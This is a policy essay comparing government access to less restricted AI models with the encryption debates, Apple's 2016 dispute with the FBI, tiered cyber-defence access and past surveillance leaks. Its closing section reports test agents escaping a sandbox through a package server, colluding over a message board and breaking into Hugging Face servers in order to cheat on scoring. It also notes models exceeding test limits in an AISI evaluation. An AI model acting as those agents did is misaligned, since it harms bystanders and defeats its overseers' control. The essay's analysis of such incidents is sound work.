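Encryption protects its user, whereas AI safeguards mostly stop the user from harming other people. Some safeguards do protect the user, such as those that steer a suicidal user towards help, but governments rarely want those removed.

Clipper failed commercially because the people who would have had to buy it were the people it exposed to surveillance. An agency that buys a less restricted model benefits from it, while the people the model might harm, such as the targets of surveillance, aren't customers. The market therefore can't be relied on to stop a harmful government model, and some other check is needed.

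The cryptographers wanted everyone to have strong encryption, with no exceptions. The closest equivalent for AI would be to give everyone the unrestricted model. Galligan wants nearly the reverse, a model with firm limits that even the state can't remove. He can still use the cryptographers' warning about exceptions, but he needs a separate argument for the limits.

The public's AI models resemble export-grade encryption in that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, much as Netscape had a weak browser and a strong one. Unlike the weak browser, which exposed its user's messages, Fable 5's filters expose no user information. They still hinder legitimate defenders, so a heavily restricted public model could leave the public somewhat less secure.

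Galligan also concedes that a model's limits don't give the precise guarantee that a cipher does. A person either has the key to a cipher or doesn't, but people can often get past a model's limits with the right prompts. He thinks this strengthens his case, because governments will find it easier to demand one exception after another. But an exception also gives up less, because AI safeguards were only partial to begin with, whereas a backdoor in a good cipher makes near-certain protection doubtful.

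### Mathematics and hosted services

Encryption was hard to control because it is mathematics that anyone can publish and copy. PGP, an email encryption program from the early 1990s, led to federal investigations and years of attempts to keep strong encryption inside the United States. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, contrasts those failed attempts with a single government directive in June 2026 that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from every user in one evening.

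Leicht similarly thinks governments lost the crypto wars because encryption was too elusive to control, while frontier AI depends on expensive central infrastructure and the goodwill of the state. If he is right, the encryption tiers of the 1990s are a poor guide to how long unequal access to AI will last. A foreign customer who disliked 40-bit encryption could find another program, but someone who loses access to the best hosted model may have no equally good alternative.

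A company can also monitor the use of a hosted model and close accounts, so it can grant an exception on a trial basis, which would have been pointless with a published cipher.

The state shares the power to withdraw a model, and that power can be abused. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in February that the lack of rules from Congress was behind the dispute over military AI. In June, Rozenshtein called the export letter against Anthropic "standardless". A government with the power to withdraw models could keep a capable model for itself and take the public's away, without interfering with anyone's encryption.

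### Apple's refusal to build a weaker iPhone

The closest precedent for asking a company to build a less protected version of its product is a dispute between Apple and the FBI. On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search Farook's work iPhone, and his employer, which owned the phone, agreed to the search. But the phone had a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Its last online backup was made more than six weeks before the attack.

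On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) called for software that would prevent the erasure, let the FBI submit guesses electronically and remove the added delays between them. The software would carry the phone's unique identifier so that it would load only on that phone. Apple could install it on its own premises and let the FBI send guesses remotely.

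Apple's open letter *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the software "too dangerous to create" and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. The US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California answered in its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) that Apple could keep the software, destroy it after use and never give the government a copy.

In a court filing that March, Apple (2016) replied that the identifier offered little protection. Apple makes one operating system for all phones of a given model and adds a device-specific signature during installation. Once the weaker system existed, adapting it to a second phone would probably take "only minutes". James Comey, the FBI's director, had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to court over other phones, and Apple expected demands covering thousands of them.

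The prosecutors were right that a stolen copy of the tool would not have been enough to open every iPhone. iPhones run only software that Apple has signed, so a thief would also have needed access to Apple's signing process. Apple had the better argument about repeated use. If police forces across the country had sent in phones every week, Apple could hardly have destroyed the tool after each one, and more of its staff would have had to handle it.

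The legal question was whether a court could use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers, to make a company write such software. In a separate case in New York, Orenstein (2016), also a magistrate judge, rejected the government's reading of the act. The California court never decided the question, because an outside company showed the FBI another way into the phone two days before the hearing, and the FBI soon got in. Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, cancelled the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot.

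Prosecutors had told the court that neither the government nor Apple knew of another method. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2018) found that the FBI had told Congress and the court the truth as it knew it, but had not searched thoroughly. The head of one FBI technical unit began asking suppliers for help only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the order. He already knew that one of them was almost 90% of the way to a solution. He said the head of the unit that had led the search "was definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could no longer go forward.

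### Buying a variant and compelling one

Apple was fighting an order, whereas AI companies have chosen to build government versions of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's custom models for national security customers as part of its work to defend democracies. The FBI also wanted to defeat a lock that protected other people's phones. An agency that buys Claude Gov is changing the tool it uses itself, so other customers have less reason to object.

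In some ways, though, the FBI asked Apple for less than military customers now get from Anthropic. A judge had approved the search of one phone, and Apple could have kept the software in its own building. Claude Gov can work on any number of tasks without a judge's approval, and Anthropic can't monitor it or switch it off. Apple warned that agencies would use its tool repeatedly, and repeated use is the reason a government buys a model.

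Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, if carried out, would have made the two cases more alike. According to Rozenshtein, if the government had demanded the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could have argued that it was only changing the terms of sale. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude would have been much more like asking for a new product, and he calls Apple's case the closest analogy.

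The government would have had a stronger legal position than the FBI did, because the Defense Production Act expressly gives it some power to compel companies. But a regulation under the act normally lets a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply. Anthropic could find that defence harder to use because it already sells the government a model trained to refuse less, although a version with further safeguards removed could still count as a new product.

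Apple also argued that forcing its engineers to write the software would be compelled speech. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a brief making a similar argument for Anthropic, that the government may not coerce a company into rewriting its code. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether the argument applies to AI training. If courts accepted it, it would protect companies that refuse, but it wouldn't prevent a willing company from selling less restricted models to the government.

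### When the comparison becomes accurate

The differences between AI and encryption shrink once the company loses control of the weights. A copied model is much like published encryption code, which nobody can take back. Even a stolen copy of the ordinary public model would be dangerous, and a permissive variant would save the thief the work of removing the safeguards.

The best reason to treat a hosted model differently from a cipher is that the company can monitor and withdraw it. But the company can lose that control without handing over a copy, as Anthropic did with the models it supplies to the Pentagon. That reason doesn't apply in classified work, where outsiders are also least likely to notice abuse.

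The comparison with escrow would also become accurate if companies built every customer's safeguards so that the state could switch them off. An intruder who gained control of the switch could then remove the safeguards too, perhaps for thousands of accounts at once. Companies might choose this design because one model with a switch is cheaper to maintain than two models. Part of it already exists, since verified-access schemes relax filters for particular accounts. The FREAK attack made websites treat modern browsers as weak ones, and an attacker could similarly try to make an AI service treat an ordinary account as a trusted one. A separate government model on separate machines avoids that problem but creates another set of weights that could be stolen.

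The third similarity is political pressure from other governments. Apple warned in 2016 that foreign governments would want whatever it built for the FBI. Prosecutors replied that any such pressure would come from Apple's own decision to do business abroad. That may be true, but it doesn't make the pressure easier to resist. A company that sells a permissive model to one state will have to explain to the next state that asks why it can't have one, and so will again be judging governments.

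The US government can block some of these requests through export controls, so government variants are less certain to spread than encryption. American foreign policy may therefore decide which states get them, and a state's alliance with the United States may matter more than its laws.

The table pairs the main AI arrangements with their nearest encryption episodes. Some of the arrangements already exist, while others are only possibilities.

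| AI arrangement | Nearest encryption episode | Lesson that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| A separate government model, such as Claude Gov | Reserved government ciphers | The state can have a special version without weakening the public's. But ciphers mainly guarded secrets, so their record says little about a tool that can attack or spy. |
| Looser filters for verified users | Export licences for banks | Exceptions are easier to justify when someone already supervises the user. |
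| One model for everyone, with a switch for the state | Key escrow | Whoever gains control of the switch gets the state's access, so keep it out of the public product. |
| A public model deliberately made worse at defence so that the state stays ahead | Export-grade encryption | The weakness will reach the state's own citizens and agencies, and will be hard to remove later. |
| An order to retrain a model against the company's wishes | Compelled software in Apple's dispute with the FBI | Make the government show that it has searched properly for another way. |
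| Weights on a government's own machines | Published encryption code | Nobody can reliably recall a copy, so settle the conditions before handing it over. |
| "Any lawful use" of an unchanged model | No close match, since Clipper required proof of legal authority before each release of a key | A promise to obey the law needs a check by someone outside the agency. |
| Models without safeguards for safety testers | Blaze's tests of the NSA's prototype cards | Testers need access to the real system to find its flaws. |

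## The argument from unequal capability

The history of encryption gives a reason only to allow a separate, less restricted government model. The main reason to want one is unequal capability. Some state bodies do more dangerous work than ordinary users, against opponents who accept no limits, and the public's model may leave them at a disadvantage.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that some lawful state work needs answers the public should not get. A red team has to carry out a real attack, and a safety tester has to see what a model does without its safeguards. These needs are hard to dispute, but they aren't unique to governments, since a bank's red team needs the same exploits. Only a few tasks, such as breaking into a foreign army's network, are reserved for the state, and those are the hardest for outsiders to check.

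Supporters also say that rivals will have unrestricted models whatever American companies decide. To a large extent, rivals already have them. In June 2026 Stamos told Hendrix that GLM 5.2, a new Chinese model, was only slightly behind Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Anyone can download its weights and train away its refusals. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that such open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months.

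This premise is sound, but it also weakens the conclusion. If a rival can download a capable model and remove its refusals, so can any government. An agency that can't get a permissive variant from Anthropic or OpenAI can still use an open model that is some months behind. The agency may have good reason to distrust Chinese weights, but a company's refusal sets it back by roughly those months.

A further premise is that states already hold dangerous knowledge under rules. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes one example, the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an American agency knows of a software flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the developer, so it can be repaired, or keep it secret for use against foreign targets. This is a useful precedent, but a model that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks would probably overwhelm a process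 that depends on officials' judgement.

The remaining premise is that defenders benefit from getting a new model first, because they can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The cyber models of 2026 tested this premise.

### Who comes first under differential access

Differential access means controlling who can use a model's advanced cyber abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. A framework published in 2025 ranks organisations by how much depends on them and how safely they could use a powerful tool, and gives an example with three tiers.

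| Tier | Who is in it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of major operating systems, large security vendors, software suppliers | The full model with minimal safeguards, even for automating plainly malicious operations |
| 2 | Smaller security vendors, start-ups, security researchers | Fewer safeguards, enough to write a test exploit but not to plan a campaign against a named target |
| 3 | Everyone else | The ordinary safeguards |

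The framework has no tier for governments as such. It counts some agencies, including the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, among the most important defenders because of their work in cyber defence. A tax office or a police force would presumably be in the third tier. The NSA is an awkward case because it also breaks into foreign systems, and the reasons for giving its defenders a model don't extend to that work.

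The framework comes closest to favouring governments when a model is extremely dangerous, for example if it could give a criminal gang the abilities of a nation state. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments would have access. The framework also warns that such tight limits could leave other defenders unprepared if someone stole the model or used it in an attack. It suggests that a government with such a model could run simulated attacks for other organisations, which would learn their weaknesses without using the model themselves.

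### What defenders gained from Mythos

Anthropic followed much the same logic when it released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. None of the launch partners was a government body, though US intelligence agencies later tested the model through the same project.

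The model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have fixed both. Anthropic said that by June its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

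KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that nobody outside those companies can count how many of the 10,000 they have fixed, because firms such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it. The public record covers only open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models as of 2 November.

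| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed an earlier count of 97 fixes for 1,596 reports on 22 May, or about one in sixteen. The share fixed has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, and released fixes protect only the users who install them.

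VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair, but both are small compared with the number of reports.

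The reports also vary in quality. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real, but they had checked only 17% of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner.

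VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That doesn't quite follow, because the number would also be low if a head start had let defenders repair the flaws in time.

Some of these gains didn't need a restricted model. A month before the Mythos release, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Stamos thinks models overtook human flaw-finders in 2025, and that Mythos stands out mainly for writing working exploits. A defender who only wants to find and repair flaws may therefore get much of the benefit from an ordinary model.

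The head start helped defenders find flaws, and it helped most where the finder could also repair the software. Apple can fix a flaw it finds in the iPhone, but a government agency that finds one has to tell Apple to get it fixed. Early access for governments therefore improves public security only if they report the flaws they find.

### When the government chose the users

In June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use the strongest models. On 12 June, an order prompted by Amazon's discovery of a way past Fable 5's safeguards took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Froman notes two other explanations for the order in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and others saw the order as a continuation of Anthropic's quarrel with the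 Pentagon.

The order was a weak security measure. Stamos said he had seen no evidence that Amazon got Fable 5 to do anything that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Chinese models couldn't do. If he was right, the order took away defenders' best tools while barely limiting attackers. EFF made the same objection.

Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed offline until 1 July. That order is consistent with tiered access, since officials had approved the users of Mythos 5 but anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Still, most defenders were not in the approved group.

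On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name them. It had agreed to the limit at the government's request but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one without any law, process or oversight.

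Anthropic's scheme had started with about 50 organisations, and on 2 June the company announced around 150 more, in over 15 countries. The government's list for GPT-5.6 was much shorter and had no published criteria. A brief delay for testing can be worthwhile. But a head start for defenders does more good when more of them get it, and they can prepare for it only if they know how to qualify.

The June order also changed the argument for governments outside the United States. Froman writes that they must choose between American models they could lose access to at any time and domestic or open ones that are slightly less capable. For France or Japan, unequal capability is therefore partly a problem of dependence on Washington. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* recommends that other countries make sure their businesses can switch to non-American models in non-American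 data centres. A permissive variant that the United States can withdraw would not solve that problem.

### How long "nobody but us" lasts

An agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed, because they run the same software as its targets. "Nobody but us" is the assumption that only one's own state can exploit a given weakness or capability. The case for secrecy depends heavily on how long that assumption stays true.

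Suppose that each year outsiders have the same chance, p, of finding a secret flaw. The chance that no outsider has found it after t years is then (1 − p)^t.

| Yearly chance that an outsider finds it | Still exclusive after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The lowest rate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits used flaws that had no public fix when researchers found them. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

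The 20% rate is the top of the range in the first version of the study by Herr and colleagues. That version found that independent researchers rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within the same year, according to Naked Security, a news site run by the security firm Sophos. Herr and colleagues later removed duplicates that came from automated tests or from one person reporting twice. Their revised figure was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The revised figure is the share of flaws that more than one party reported, so it isn't strictly a yearly rate.

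Neither study measures exactly what an agency needs to know. Herr and colleagues studied popular products, which many people search for flaws, often for a reward, so their figure may be too high for obscure software. Ablon and Bogart's rate may be too low because it counts only discoveries that became public. It would leave out, for example, a discovery that Russian intelligence kept secret.

The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because new exploits seem to be lost faster than it implies. By Ablon and Bogart's own estimates, about a quarter of exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, whereas a steady loss of 5.7% a year would have eliminated only about 8% by then.

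An agency is also less likely to keep a whole stockpile of flaws exclusive than a single flaw. If it holds ten flaws, and outsiders finding one doesn't affect their chance of finding another, the chance that all ten are still exclusive after two years is 0.31 at the lower rate and 0.01 at 20%. The agency wouldn't know which ones outsiders had found.

AI will probably raise these rates. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on handling flaw reports, expects more repairs that several parties have to coordinate, because AI-assisted finders are auditing the same widely used code (Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). Anthropic's ledger shows early signs of this. VulnCheck found that findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so part of the jump may be delayed bookkeeping, and the count doesn't convert into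 a yearly rate. But 1,670 is more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and most of those flaws had been on record for only a few months.

How far the rates rise depends partly on how many flaws there are. If the supply is limited, everyone with a good model will soon find the same ones. If it is huge, or if programmers add new flaws as fast as others remove them, two searchers may seldom find the same flaw. Stamos considers this an open question.

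A secret flaw found with an exclusive model also carries a new kind of risk. It may be quite safe while no other model can find it, but easy to find once the public's models catch up, so an agency could lose many of its secrets at about the same time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported another advance in flaw-finding in November, so a new version may find flaws that the previous one missed.

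Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted of the RAND figures that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last for years, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one. AI strengthens the case for disclosure by making rediscovery more likely. An agency that uses a less restricted model to stockpile undisclosed flaws will find more of them, but each will probably be useful for less time and more dangerous to the country's own citizens. If the agency instead reports the flaws it finds, it doesn't need exclusive access to the model.

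### What a lasting gap would cost

Even if a head start helps defenders, a long one could do harm. The Economist argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models as strong as Mythos, their eventual release would cause a sudden jump in publicly available capabilities that nobody outside the approved group had prepared for.

The obvious reply is to keep the gap short. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, two months after Mythos Preview, a gap far shorter than several generations. The shock is a strong reason not to give governments sole use of the best model for years. It is a much weaker reason not to give them a version of the public's model that refuses less, because the public would still get each general improvement at the same time and could adapt to it.

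Critics also worry about concentrated power. The Stimson Center says that limits on access leave a handful of companies and US agencies in control of the technology, and that officials can use the limits to discipline a company they dislike. In the extreme, exclusive access could help a government escape the checks on its power. Defenders of staged release can reply that the group of users grows over time, and Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. That helps only if the group does grow, and someone still has to choose who joins it. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce the danger, but the June 2026 approvals had neither.

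The best-supported objection is that focusing on access draws effort away from repair. The Stimson Center notes that while Washington was restricting models, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. Anthropic's spending also favoured access. When it launched its project, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview but donated only $4 million to open-source security organisations.

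Anthropic would answer that the model also helps fix flaws. Many of its partners use Mythos to write fixes and to check software before releasing it, and since June the company has said that its support will shift from finding flaws to fixing them. The open-source figures suggest that this shift is far from complete. Maintainers still need time to check reports and release safe fixes, and more access to flaw-finding models adds to the reports waiting for them.

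A government could partly answer this objection by attaching conditions to its own access. It could require agencies that search for flaws with a permissive model to report those they find in widely used software, unless the officials who run the equities process agree to an exception. An agency could also send a tested repair with each report, or pay someone to write one, so that its findings don't just add to the thousands of flaws that open-source maintainers have yet to fix.

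## The argument from leakage

Even if an agency reports every flaw its model finds, the model itself can still leak or be stolen. A less restricted model would be an attractive target, like the stored encryption keys that Abelson and colleagues warned about.

Nobody knows how often outsiders gain access meant for governments. Agencies seldom announce their losses, some thefts go unnoticed, and wiretap systems that stay secure don't make the news. Four well-known failures show how outsiders get in and what harm follows, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

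### Four cases of access that escaped

Phone networks usually have a built-in feature that sends the police copies of a suspect's calls. In early 2003 a software upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson, added this feature to Vodafone Greece's exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that staff use to enter warrants. That program also keeps a list of authorised taps, which an auditor can compare with the taps that are running.

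In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis describe how intruders took advantage of this. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, they planted software that switched on taps directly and hid them from Vodafone's technicians. For about seven months, it copied calls from about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the foreign and defence ministers and an employee of the US embassy. Vodafone began to investigate only because an update to the rogue software had stopped some text messages from arriving.

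The intruders had gained access to a feature meant for the police and used it without the authorization police needed. Vodafone could shut them out by removing their software. Greek authorities later suspected American intelligence, and in 2015 they issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official.

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed a subtler compromise in December 2015. Its NetScreen firewalls encrypted links between offices using keys chosen with Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Dual EC uses two public points on a curve, P and Q. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains that anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can predict the generator's output.

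If the generator's current secret is s, it outputs most of one coordinate of the point sQ, then uses sP to make its next secret. An eavesdropper who knows d can multiply sQ by d to get sP, since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and can then work out the next secret and everything after it. Juniper's firewalls revealed 30 of the 32 bytes needed, which left only 65,536 possibilities to try.

Juniper used its own Q, and nobody has shown that anyone held the matching key. The attackers didn't need that key, because they replaced Juniper's Q with one whose key they knew. They could then decrypt customers' traffic just by intercepting it. Juniper had said in 2013 that a second generator protected its customers from this weakness, but a programming error kept that generator from running in the default settings.

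*Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that the exposed customers included telecoms companies and US military agencies. According to former employees it quotes, the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC. The investigation also says that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government changed Q in 2012. If this is right, a feature that Juniper added to satisfy the US military may have helped China spy on that military.

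The NSA's hacking tools did more widespread damage. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that Microsoft and outside researchers traced to the agency. On 14 April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

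On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In this case a finished capability had leaked, and the NSA could not switch it off once it was public. Victims could protect themselves only by installing the patch.

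In autumn 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American telecoms companies. By December the White House had counted nine affected companies. The hackers took large numbers of call records, intercepted the communications of a few people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance, from which China could learn whom American investigators were watching. They seem to have got in mainly through poorly secured network equipment, so the wiretap systems probably didn't cause the break-in, but those systems made it more valuable to the hackers. Abelson and colleagues had noted a similar case at Google, where Chinese agents broke into a database of surveillance targets.

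The phone companies and Juniper could close an access point once they knew about it, even if they couldn't recover what the intruders had already intercepted. The NSA could not recall its leaked tools. Similarly, a developer that discovered a theft could shut out someone using a stolen login to a less restricted model, but not someone who had copied the model itself.

### What could leak from a model

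The table ranks what could escape, starting with the most serious loss.

| What leaks | Likely damage | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a permissive model | Highest, since the thief can use it for new attacks without filters or monitoring | No |
| Outputs, such as a store of working exploits | High, but limited to the software they attack | Only by repairing that software, machine by machine |
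| A method of removing safeguards | Moderate, since it works only on models the user can already reach | Often for a hosted model, not for a copied one |
| Login credentials | Lowest, if someone notices quickly | Yes, by closing the account |

EternalBlue was a single exploit, and installing Microsoft's patch protected a machine from it. Someone who stole a model trained to write exploits could keep using it to write new ones, and no software update would disable the model.

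An agency's stored outputs pose a risk even when the company hosts the model. If the agency used the model to build a collection of secret exploits, a leak of that collection could lead to another attack like WannaCry, even if no one stole the model's weights.

A method of removing safeguards is harder to rank. A jailbreak for a hosted model works for anyone until the company blocks it, as Anthropic did within three weeks in June 2026. A method for training away refusals is useless without the weights, and people who download open models can already train away their refusals. Leaking both the method and the weights of an ordinary model is dangerous because a thief could then make the model permissive.

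Logins are probably the easiest to steal, because every user has one. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a few people in a private online chat got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used details of Anthropic's practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where to find the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported this account.

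The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and the reports describe access to the model, not a copy of its weights. But the group still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the breach. Anthropic could not have cut off that access sooner without knowing about it. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. Lindner was guessing, though a foreign intelligence service would certainly have had more resources than the group.

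There is less public evidence about how well companies guard model weights. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that no company could yet reliably keep out the most capable states. Security has probably improved since then, but so have the models that help people break into computer systems. Giving a government the weights adds another place to steal them from without making the company's own copies any safer.

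### How the risk grows with access

Suppose each organisation with access has the same chance, p, of a breach in a given year. The chance that at least one of n organisations has a breach that year is then 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance for each organisation | 40 organisations | 200 organisations | 400 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 2% | 55% | 98% | Over 99% |

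If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of a breach each year, a breach somewhere is unlikely in any one year with 40 organisations and very likely with 400. Anthropic's scheme for Mythos had grown to about 200 organisations by June 2026, which would put the chance at 63%. The 0.5% rate is only an example, since nobody has measured the real one. It may be too low for stolen logins, as Lindner's estimate that thousands of people at the first partner companies had access suggests. It may be too high for stolen weights, because most of those companies never held any.

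The formula assumes that one organisation's breach doesn't change the chance of another's. Shared suppliers break this assumption. If all 400 organisations used the same login service and that service were their only weak point, the yearly chance of a breach would be 0.5%, not 87%, but a breach would expose all of them. Juniper's customers were in roughly this position, since they all ran software that one group had altered.

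The assumption fails in the other direction when attackers are determined, because a state that can't break into one organisation can try the next, and will probably start with the weakest. The Mythos group got in through a contractor rather than one of Anthropic's partners, so a count of partners would not have included it. Organisations also differ in how attractive they are to attackers. An intelligence agency may have better defences than a software company, but more foreign spies are trying to get past them.

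The arithmetic is a stronger argument against wide access than against access for one agency. If 40 companies already have a model and each has a 0.5% chance of a breach per year, adding an agency with the same risk raises the yearly chance of at least one breach from 18.2% to 18.6%. The increase matters more if the agency gets something the companies don't have, such as a more permissive version or a copy of the weights. The most important factor is how many places hold the version that would do the most harm.

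### A break-in without a thief

A model can also do harm outside its owner's control without anyone stealing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text. Many copies of the models worked as agents, each on its own task in an isolated virtual computer. They had no direct internet connection, but could fetch software from an internal package server. The agents found flaws in that server, used it to exchange messages, and on 8 July reached the internet through it.

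From there they attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked the attack to its own models.

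OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full abilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the usual classifiers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company had left out its usual instructions to the model and the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble.

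Those safeguards would probably have helped a great deal. In later tests, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what to look for by then, so both figures may be optimistic.

Reduced safeguards weren't the only cause. Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some of its training had rewarded cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A permissive version of a finished product wouldn't necessarily behave the same way, but a government might well set it a hard task, leave it to work for days, and let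 it use a network with undiscovered flaws.

A red team gains nothing from a model that attacks bystanders, so it has no reason to give up the instructions and monitoring that keep the model on its task. In classified work, the agency would have to run that monitoring itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a smaller incident a few weeks later. OpenAI (2026) reports that in an evaluation that began on 25 July, the institute switched off the models' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access so they could work as a real attacker would. The institute found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test's limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another company's models for the rest. In one of its cases, GPT-5.6 Sol made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the set-up didn't work.

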